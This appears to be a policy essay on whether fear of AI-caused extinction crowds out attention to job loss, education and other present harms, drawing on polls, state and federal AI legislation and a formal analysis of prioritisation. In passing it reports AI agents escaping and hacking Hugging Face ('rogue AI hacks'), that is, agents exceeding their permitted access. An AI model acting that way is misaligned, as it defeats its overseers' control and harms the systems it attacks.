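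The Ipsos poll is more useful for comparing harms, because Ipsos asked about several of them in the same way. It found that 65% of people saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. It also found that 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is close to the "cognitive surrender" that critics fear in students. So a month after the warnings, worry about extinction had not displaced either of these worries. However, Ipsos had no earlier results for these questions, so worry about jobs could have been even higher in August.

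People also want the government to deal with both. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an AP-NORC poll taken before the November midterm elections. About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the reporters that job loss was his main concern and imagined self-driving trucks on the road day and night, but he also brought up *The Terminator*.

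Like the experiments, the AP-NORC poll did not make anyone choose. When pollsters do ask people to choose, AI as a whole ranks low. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed expected extinction and still left AI out of their top two. The survey predates the September warnings, but if most people who expect extinction do not put AI among their top two issues, their fear is unlikely to be displacing concern about jobs.

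*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. This would be expected if worry about one harm increased worry about others, but it could equally reflect a general dislike of AI or distrust of the people who sell it.

### Whether worry about jobs fell as worry about extinction rose

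Repeated polls are a better test than a single poll because they show whether the two worries move in opposite directions. YouGov has the longest series on extinction. In 2023 it reported that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the ...". The figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) put it at 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

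Workers' fears for their own jobs hardly changed in that time. The share who worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. It did not rise when fewer people feared extinction or fall when that fear returned, as it should have if worry came from a finite pool.

Answers to one of YouGov's questions did change as the distraction argument predicts. In August 2024, 48% of workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, and by June 2025 31% did. But YouGov asked these workers what they expected, not how worried they were, and the fall may have begun before concern about extinction started to rise. Other pollsters who asked about jobs in general found the opposite trend over a longer period. The table shows these questions alongside those on extinction and education,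 with the trends from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which drew on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| Workers worried about losing their job or hours | 34% (August 2024) | 35% (June 2025) | YouGov |
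| Workers who expect fewer jobs in their industry | 48% (August 2024) | 31% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
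| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |

Worry about extinction and worry about jobs have both grown on the American left, whereas worry about jobs should have fallen relative to the right if fear of extinction had displaced it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 68%.

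The match is not exact, since not all Democrats are liberals and the two pollsters started in different years. It also does not show that one fear caused the other. Democrats may have turned against AI because Trump supports its rapid development, which could have raised both fears. Their pessimism about jobs might also have grown faster without talk of extinction, although Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments.

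The surveys also differ in quality. Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos recruit people at random, but YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and Roser warns that such panels can produce very biased results. Prolific's volunteers are not a random sample either, but this matters less in an experiment, because the people who read different headlines all come from the same pool.

The job and education trends in the table end by June 2026, so they cannot show the effect of the September warnings. However, Quinnipiac asked one relevant question in both March and September. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. Three weeks of intense publicity about extinction had apparently made people neither less nor noticeably more worried about AI's effect on their everyday lives.

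### Worry about education

Pollsters ask about education less often than about jobs, and the answers depend heavily on the choices they offer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, with no middle option, and 64% chose harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey, which questioned 1,320 adults in June and July, let people say the good and bad effects would be equal. Only 40% expected a negative effect on education and skills over the next ten years, while 29% expected a positive one. For jobs, 58% expected a negative effect and 12% a positive one.

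Experience with AI seems to affect worry about education. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 49% expected it to harm education and 14% expected it to help. Among heavy users, 31% expected it to harm education and 44% expected it to help. The two groups differed far less about jobs, with 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users pessimistic. Education is therefore the harm on which people are most divided. Even if nobody talked about extinction, campaigners who want more attention for education would have to persuade many regular users that there is a problem.

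### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people and concluded that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise the public. Extinction did worst in every demographic group. This runs against Hilgartner and Bosk's model, which suggests that a subject as dramatic as extinction should be easy to campaign on.

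They offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and may dismiss a message that contains one. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress seem unrealistic. They also engage more readily with events they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child being harmed by a chatbot much more easily than a takeover by machines. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who already campaign against extinction are unusual in being moved by such warnings, and so overestimate their effect on everyone else.

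Search data showed a similar pattern. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until reports in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots. That evidence predates the warnings of September 2026, so public interest in extinction may now be greater. The test also measured which messages could move people to act, not whether hearing one made them care less about another. The "children" theme gives little guidance on schools, because the paper's main examples of harm to young people concern mental health and relationships.

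Trippenbach and colleagues want rules against catastrophic risks, including extinction, and recommend campaigning on everyday concerns because they expect this to create demand for such rules. On their account, worry about jobs and children helps the effort to prevent extinction, so the people most afraid of extinction have a practical reason to talk about other harms. Workers would gain from this only if the resulting laws also protected jobs, and a law requiring safety tests for powerful models could satisfy the campaigners without doing so.

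## What legislatures, the press and funders have done

Polls and experiments cannot settle whether concern about extinction draws attention away from other harms, because people can stay worried about their jobs while the institutions that could protect those jobs turn to something else. In December 2023 Grunewald, whose data Swoboda and colleagues later used, looked for signs of such a shift in policy, web searches, social media and grants. He complained that people on both sides had made confident claims about distraction without checking them. He also disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to those who worry about extinction than to those who concentrate on present harms.

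### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Interest in existential risk from AI rose sharply in spring 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and others issued their warnings. Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, critics and organisations connected with present harms. His model assumed that interest in AI as a whole drives interest in both existential risk and each of the 14, and that their other causes are unrelated. If so, any correlation that remains after controlling for interest in AI as a whole must be the effect of interest in existential risk.

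He measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much each series usually varies. He estimated that when interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose by 0.3. Both effects are fairly weak. For ten of the 14, the estimate was too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. The only other clear effects were a small fall for "AI ethics" and a rise for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises the industry's claims. Both falls were for topics and both rises were for critics, which might happen if reporters writing about extinction asked a critic for a reply, but four results are too few to establish a pattern.

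Searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the warnings than in the months before, even though the model estimates that interest in extinction reduced them. But as Grunewald noted, people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The assumption about unrelated causes can easily fail. For example, a newspaper article that mentions both extinction and the Algorithmic Justice League could lead readers to look up both, even if interest in one doesn't cause interest in the other. Grunewald accepted that his model probably missed some causes and called the estimates weak evidence. They are even weaker as a test of Mollick's complaint, because neither job loss nor education was among the 14.

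Critics who concentrate on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, each had a sudden jump in followers at around that time. Searches and follower counts reflect readers' interest, but someone would have to count the articles on each harm over the same months to find out what editors published.

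Funders also continued to support the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

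Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect plans they made before the warnings. Grunewald thought the grants ruled out only the worst and most immediate losses. The grants went to organisations best known for work on discrimination, not on displaced workers or schools. They also cover only one side in one year, so they don't show how funders divide their money between extinction and other harms today.

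### What governments included and left out

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, was the main Western AI policy to follow the spring warnings. It covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job displacement as well as the safety of powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

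The British government chose a narrower focus for its AI Safety Summit a few days later. Three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or "the potential for mass automation", but thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with those better.

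Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the order's evidence against it, because an international meeting is a natural place to discuss a risk that is necessarily global. That reason justifies the summit's focus only if someone else does take up automation. A summit can also cover much less than a government can, since the order could give separate tasks to many federal agencies, while ministers at a two-day meeting had to share one timetable.

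The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) lists the order's repeal among the Trump administration's early steps away from AI regulation. The new president wanted less regulation of AI altogether, so both workers and people worried about catastrophe lost whatever the order would have done for them.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. These risks included the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute therefore dropped its focus on one present harm, bias, but kept fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. The change of name had more to do with crime and national security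 than with human extinction.

The European Union prioritised some AI harms over others in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code sets out how makers of the most powerful models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four "systemic risks" that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job loss and damage to education are not among them. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later took it off the compulsory list.

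The code covers only one part of the Act, so this list alone is weak evidence that catastrophe has pushed out other concerns. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) notes that the Act has separate frameworks for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses, which include software that screens job applicants or marks exams. European legislators therefore dealt with some harms to workers and students elsewhere in the Act. Neither framework does much about employers who replace staff with AI or students who get chatbots to write their essays.

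### State laws in 2025 and 2026

American states provide the best record of what legislators do about different AI harms, because they have passed far more AI laws than Congress. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Mondaq reported that more than 1,500 were under consideration in 2026. Measured by the number of bills, state legislatures' attention to AI has grown, so it is not a fixed amount to be divided among different harms.

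The number of new laws has not clearly risen along with the number of bills. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, 12 fewer than by the same date in 2025. *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (Transparency Coalition, 2026) reported 84 in the first half of the year, compared with 73 in the first ten months of 2025 (Transparency Coalition, 2025). The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its 2026 figure includes some measures that legislatures had passed but governors had not yet signed.

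The table shows the main counts, including those for chatbots that simulate a companion and for frontier models, the most capable systems, which few companies can afford to build.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills in state legislatures | 1,208 | more than 1,500 | MultiState; Mondaq |
| AI laws by 1 July | 121 | 109 | Brennen |
| States with new AI laws by 1 July | 39 | 29 | Brennen |
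| AI laws, by another count | 73 (to late October) | 84 (to 30 June) | Transparency Coalition |
| Companion chatbot laws | 2 (whole year) | 14 (to 1 July) | Brennen |
| Frontier-safety laws | 2 (whole year) | 1 passed by legislators but not yet enacted (early July) | Brennen |

California and New York enacted frontier-safety laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. These laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, are the closest American states have come to legislating against extinction. Over the same period, many more legislators, from both parties, turned to regulating chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026. Concern about present harm to children produced far more laws than concern about catastrophe.

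State legislatures also considered more bills on employment than on frontier safety in 2025. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 bills that could affect private companies. Employment made up 9.6% of its classification, compared with 2.9% for frontier and foundation models and 5.4% for a separate "AI safety" category. The count leaves out most bills on public education and workforce training. That omission could be large, since 685 of 980 AI bills in a wider database placed no obligation on industry (Future of Privacy Forum, *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental*, 2025).

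However, "employment" bills on AI usually address how employers use it to choose, monitor or dismiss workers, rather than job loss. New laws in 2026 went beyond making employers tell applicants about AI and required audits and reports, according to National Law Review's *AI Legislation* (2026). These laws could make a dismissal fairer, but an employer could still replace a whole department with AI.

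A few laws address job displacement. New York barred its state and local governments from using AI in ways that would displace government workers, according to Free State Foundation (2026). California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 and SB 947, according to National Law Review's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). SB 951 requires employers to give detailed notice when AI leads to job displacement. SB 947 requires human involvement when software helps to discipline or dismiss someone. Several of the state's new AI laws built on an order about workforce disruption he had issued in May.

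Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot companies to protect children, and AB 1159, which extends privacy protection for student data to colleges. Transparency Coalition reported that other states told education officials to draw up rules for AI, restricted students' devices during the school day and affirmed that public school teachers must be human. States are still legislating on schools, but few of these measures deal directly with the harm that Mollick described, in which students learn less because a chatbot does their work.

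California's legislators dealt with all these subjects while fear of extinction was in the news. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom signed two laws that created the first state framework for independent AI audits, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* The laws on workers and children came in the same year. Earlier, the state's first frontier-safety law and its first companion chatbot law had taken effect on the same day, 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

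This is evidence that an active legislature can deal with catastrophe and everyday harms in the same session. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the September warnings, because Californian legislators had written these bills before Coxon resigned, and the warnings came too late to change what they worked on that year.

Separate bills may make it easier to deal with both present harms and extinction risk. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a shift from broad AI laws to bills on particular harms. A campaigner who worries that an extinction bill will leave out present harms has less to fear if another legislator is sponsoring a bill on those harms. But bills still compete for committee time, and a count of introduced bills leaves out those that legislators never had time to write.

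### Industry support for laws against disasters

An article in *MIT Technology Review* argued in October 2026 that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills against disasters while leaving common harms unaddressed. If so, this would be a serious form of crowding out, because a company could satisfy the demand for regulation by supporting a law that hardly affects its ordinary business.

Some evidence supports the claim about industry support. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier-safety law, SB 315, after opposing similar efforts elsewhere, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). In September OpenAI also dropped its opposition to four Californian bills. AI Central argues that the companies whose practices caused the Hugging Face incident largely wrote the political response to it, and that audits and federal assessments would cost small competitors proportionally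 more.

Anthropic's draft federal law would let the government ask a court to block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The bill would not cover a chatbot that left thousands of students unable to write an essay, or a product that put thousands of people out of work.

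But technology companies have also fought laws meant to prevent disasters. In 2024 they lobbied hard against SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that could help cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) thought they objected mainly to outside audits and whistleblower protections, because these would force them to do what they already claimed to be doing. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which legislators had weakened after further lobbying, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

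With OpenAI's support, Illinois has since required yearly outside audits, which the industry fought two years earlier. OpenAI's reasons could include public pressure, the escape of its own agents or a wish to have one standard that other states copy. Anthropic has committed to having third-party evaluators inside the company, AI Central reports, and its draft bill provides for periodic evaluation by an independent body. But in December 2026 the CCIA, a technology trade association, was still warning about the cost of complying with different state laws on AI safety and chatbots (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

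A bill's strictness seems to predict whether it passes better than the kind of harm it addresses does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier-safety bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest failed while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Gluck and colleagues found a similar pattern in bills on everyday uses of AI in 2025. Legislators often removed requirements to assess or manage risks and left a duty to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Legislators have weakened both kinds of bill, whereas one would expect strong laws against catastrophe and weak laws on everything else if concern about extinction were displacing protections for workers and consumers.

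SB 53 was too narrow to cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. *The Progressive* complains that politicians have pushed aside the 2023 warning about extinction, which is the opposite of *MIT Technology Review*'s complaint. Its writer points out that Californian companies must report a catastrophe within 15 days, but no public body can shut down the system responsible.

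### How far common harms have gone unaddressed

State legislatures have acted on some common harms, so the claim that these go unaddressed is too broad. By Brennen's count, states passed 14 companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 and at least six that restrict health insurers' use of AI. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) evidently leaves out a good deal. On 3 August it listed frontier-safety laws from Illinois and New York as enacted but nothing under employment or health care, although several states had passed health insurance laws by then.

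The claim is more convincing for discrimination and liability. Legislators in many states proposed making companies liable for harm from AI tools, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that none of those bills had passed by mid-year. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. The largest loss was in Colorado, where legislators replaced a pioneering 2024 law before it had much effect.

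The explanations for Colorado's retreat have little to do with extinction. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, blames the retreat on a campaign by more than 150 industry lobbyists that removed the ban on algorithmic discrimination and the duty to assess a system's effects. Governor Jared Polis had worried about the original law's effect on innovation from the day he signed it. Trump also threatened in December 2025 to sue states over AI laws he considered burdensome and to withhold federal broadband funding.

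Trump's order may also explain why so many chatbot bills passed. It exempted child safety laws from the federal campaign against state regulation, so a cautious legislator could sponsor a chatbot bill with less fear of a lawsuit. Brennen thinks the exemption may have influenced which laws states passed, although he expects that child safety would have attracted attention anyway. The number of chatbot laws, 14, is therefore an imperfect measure of how much legislators care about children compared with extinction.

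Job loss fits the *MIT Technology Review* argument better than child safety does. California's notice requirement and New York's limit on its own agencies are modest compared with a forecast that AI could do most paid work. But states have not done much more about extinction. Only three have frontier-safety laws, which mostly require plans, reports and audits. It would therefore be hard to show that legislators failed to protect workers because they were focused on extinction.

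Some critics who call talk of doom a distraction accept that it has produced few laws. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* says that widespread panic "yielded little legislative action" and attributes this to lawmakers' fear of losing ground to China. That fear would discourage regulation of every kind of AI harm.

### Congress and the risk of pre-emption

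Crowding out is more plausible in Congress, which has much less room on its agenda than the 50 state legislatures combined. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, concentrates on frontier models. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) support that approach and want a second law on consumer harms. They would leave jobs and energy use "for another day or different legislative vehicles", because a narrower agenda could attract both parties.

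Schonander and MacCarthy openly propose postponing action on job loss while acting on catastrophe. They think including jobs would make agreement harder, which could be true even if catastrophe were not on the agenda. They do not argue that extinction matters more than work, but workers waiting for help would still lose out if Congress took their advice and never returned to job loss.

A federal law meant to prevent extinction could also take away people's existing protection against other AI harms. Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning that it can replace them or forbid states to pass their own, so it could pass a law against disasters and pre-empt state laws on everything else. The plans that politicians and companies have published mostly don't go that far. Mondaq expects the Obernolte-Trahan draft to suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years and leave much of the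 rest intact.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the company's draft bill would let states keep their own laws on subjects such as the protection of children and whistleblowers, as well as ordinary legal liability. The thezvi blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him but objects that the federal standard would be too weak to justify overriding state safety laws. The draft's pre-emption therefore threatens rules against catastrophe at least as much as rules about chatbots for children.

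The White House's framework of March 2026 was broader. MacCleery argues that it would remove state protections in insurance, housing and financial services and put little in their place. That would be a heavy loss for people facing present harms, but the motive was deregulation, and the framework would also have overridden state laws on AI safety.

Members of Congress can address the dangers of powerful AI, harm to children and job loss at the same time. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have jointly sponsored a bill that would require developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department and another, the GUARD Act, that would ban AI companions for children. In April 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* described the GUARD Act as the most likely of the current AI bills to become law. Hawley also wants to ban driverless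 vehicles to protect truck drivers' jobs.

### Narayanan's change of mind

Narayanan, Lazar and Howard made the distraction argument on the day the extinction statement came out. After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he wanted to "explicitly admit that I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier and said so in talks and podcasts, so the experiments were not the reason.

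Narayanan distinguished between two kinds of distraction. The first occurs in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi tested. The second occurs among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, when campaigners against extinction win time and concessions from politicians at the expense of campaigners against present harms. He thought neither had happened. He argued that the two coalitions had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

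Connecticut's 74-page 2026 law, for example, covers chatbots, employment decisions and protection for minors, and it also protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers. Legislators left out the safety assessments and audits that Illinois required. People worried about catastrophe got one of the measures they wanted, but the bill was mainly about other harms, and they had more reason than anyone else to feel crowded out by it.

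Narayanan's admission deserves some weight because he gave up an argument he had made in public and still disagrees with many people who fear extinction. But it only covers events up to 2025. Since then, companies have begun to ask for frontier legislation, and staff at Anthropic have warned that extinction could come within years. A coalition that had little power to push others aside in 2023 might have more now.

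### What would have passed without the extinction debate

These counts don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. Legislatures might have passed 20 chatbot laws instead of 14, Colorado might have kept its law, or Congress might have spent the summer of 2026 on retraining workers. But politicians might also have given AI less attention and passed fewer laws on employment.

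If work on frontier safety crowded out work on other AI harms, states with frontier-safety laws would tend to be less active on those harms. California, Illinois and New York have such laws and are among the most active. But they also have large legislatures, big technology or finance industries and Democratic majorities, any of which could lead them to pass more AI laws of every kind, so comparing states does not settle the question. A better comparison would follow similar states over several years and check whether those that took up frontier safety then introduced fewer bills on jobs and schools than those that did not.

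The 2027 legislative sessions offer a chance to test the distraction argument, because they will be the first for which legislators choose their bills after the September warnings. In October 2026 Josh Becker, a California state senator, proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act that would make large developers spend a fixed share of their research on safety. He justified it by calling AI an "existential risk", according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The distraction argument will gain evidence it has so far lacked if bills like his multiply in some legislatures while bills on displaced workers and students' learning become rarer there but not in other states.

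## What it means to give one harm priority

Giving a harm priority can mean reserving a fixed share of spending for it, as in Becker's bill, but people also use "priority" in at least three other senses. The table shows what each sense would involve if a government gave extinction priority over job loss.

| Kind of priority | What it requires | What the government might do |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing for job loss until extinction is no longer a danger | Refuse to pay for retraining until it considers AI safe |
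| Proportional | A larger share for extinction | Spend 70% of its AI budget on extinction and 30% on job loss |
| Sequential | Extinction first, because the danger or the chance to act comes first | Pass a law on dangerous models this year and one on job loss next year |
| Marginal | The next unit of effort for extinction | Assign the next official it hires to extinction |

### How people talk past each other

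Campaigners rarely ask for absolute priority. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, quotes the 2023 extinction statement at the end of a chapter that also covers harms already affecting thousands of people. But opponents sometimes think campaigners want absolute priority. If a safety researcher says that preventing extinction must come first, a head teacher may think the researcher means that supervised exams can wait until AI is safe. If the researcher only wants more money spent on preventing extinction than on supervised exams, the two may not disagree.

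Absolute priority would make sense if preventing extinction "trumped" protecting jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) takes this term from the philosopher James Griffin, who used it to mean that even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. A government that believed this would have to accept permanent mass unemployment in return for a one-in-a-trillion cut in the chance of extinction. Griffin also described a weaker relation, in which the first value takes priority only once people have enough of the second. On that view, a government might guarantee everyone an income and then spend whatever it had left on preventing extinction.

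Proportional and marginal priority are easy to confuse. Suppose one official wants 70% of an AI budget to go to preventing extinction and another wants the next £1 million to go to schools. Both can have what they want if preventing extinction already receives 80%.

Sequential priority concerns the order in which a government acts, not how much it spends. Lazar and his co-authors made a sequential claim in 2023 when they argued that harms people could reduce immediately should come first. Someone who wants most AI spending over the next 20 years to go towards preventing extinction could agree with them about what to address this year. Schonander and MacCarthy's plan for Congress is also sequential, because it deals with frontier models before jobs.

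In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a general reason for dealing with early problems first. If a challenge arrives next year, people living five years later have no chance to work on it. He admitted that few people had scrutinised this reasoning. It doesn't always give extinction priority, because large job losses could come before any system is capable of killing everyone.

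Calling a harm "urgent" does not settle which harm should come first either, because damage to education and extinction can both fit the same definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges urgency by how often harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how little time remains to intervene. Damage to education is urgent by the first measure because it is already happening. Extinction has never happened, but if Hubinger is right that it could come within a decade, there may be little time left to prevent it.

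People who take extinction seriously can still disagree about marginal claims, which concern where additional resources should go. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) finds it odd that warnings about AI-designed viruses lead to alarm about AI but not about under-investment in epidemiology. He makes the same point about nuclear disarmament. He also wants more social science on how people could resist domination by AI. Someone could accept everything Coxon says about the danger and still agree with Benthall that the next million should go to public health.

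### Why the worst harm need not receive everything

Each additional bit of effort on a problem usually achieves less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. The first people to inspect a dangerous model find the obvious faults, and later ones have to search harder. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt argues that the first book on superintelligence matters much more than the 101st.

Suppose a government has 10 units of effort, such as teams of officials, to divide between harm A and harm B. If it spends x units on A and y units on B, the benefits are:

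Benefit from A = 90 × ln(1 + x)

Benefit from B = 30 × ln(1 + y)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The same effort does three times as much good on A as on B, so A is clearly the more important harm. But a small amount of extra effort adds benefit at a rate of 90/(1 + x) on A and 30/(1 + y) on B. If one rate is higher, the government can do more good by moving effort there, so at the best split the two are equal:

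90/(1 + x) = 30/(1 + y), with x + y = 10

This simplifies to 1 + x = 3(1 + y), which gives x = 8 and y = 2. The table compares that split with three others.

| Units on A | Units on B | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 216 | 0 | 216 |
| 8 | 2 | 198 | 33 | 231 |
| 5 | 5 | 161 | 54 | 215 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The best split gives A, the worse harm, four times as much effort as B, so A has proportional priority. Giving all the effort to A is hardly better than dividing it equally.

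Now suppose other people have already spent 8 units on A and nothing on B, and the government has only 2 units. Those 2 units would add 33 to the total if spent on B and 18 if spent on A, so the government should spend both on B. B has marginal priority even though A is the worse harm and deserves most of the total spending.

The answer changes if returns do not diminish. If every unit spent on A added 90 and every unit spent on B added 30, the government should spend everything on A, however much others had already spent on A.

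Even with diminishing returns, B gets nothing if A is important enough. With these curves and 10 units to spend, that happens once A is at least 11 times as important as B, so much depends on how large the expected loss from extinction is. Effort can also have increasing returns, at least for a while. For example, winning half the votes needed to pass a law protects nobody. Cotton-Barratt thinks returns are more likely to increase within an organisation than across a whole field, but says that some people he respects think he overstates how often returns diminish.

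### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody knows the benefit curves for real harms. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, often estimate three things instead: a problem's importance (how much good solving it would do), its tractability (how much of it a given amount of extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort it receives now).

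Cotton-Barratt made the framework precise by splitting the value of extra work into three factors:

Value of one extra unit of work = (value gained ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in work) × (% increase in work ÷ one extra unit of work)

The factors measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, so the equation is true by definition. Neglectedness depends only on the total amount of work, because one extra person is a larger percentage increase in a small field than in a large one. He prefers to call it "uncrowdedness", since people sometimes use "neglected" to mean that a problem deserves more attention than it gets.

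Suppose solving problem A completely would be worth 1,000 points and solving problem B would be worth 100. A has 200 people working on it and B has 10. In both cases, 1% more staff would solve another 0.1% of the problem. One more person would increase A's staff by 0.5% and solve another 0.05% of problem A, which is worth half a point. The same person would increase B's staff by 10% and solve another 1% of problem B, which is worth one point. So the next person should work on B, even though A is ten times as important.

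A very low score on any factor can rule a problem out. A perpetual motion machine would be wonderful and hardly anybody is working on one, but Cotton-Barratt would not recommend working on it because it seems impossible. Somebody who thought no amount of work could reduce the chance of extinction from AI would have to reject extinction as a priority for the same reason, however bad it would be.

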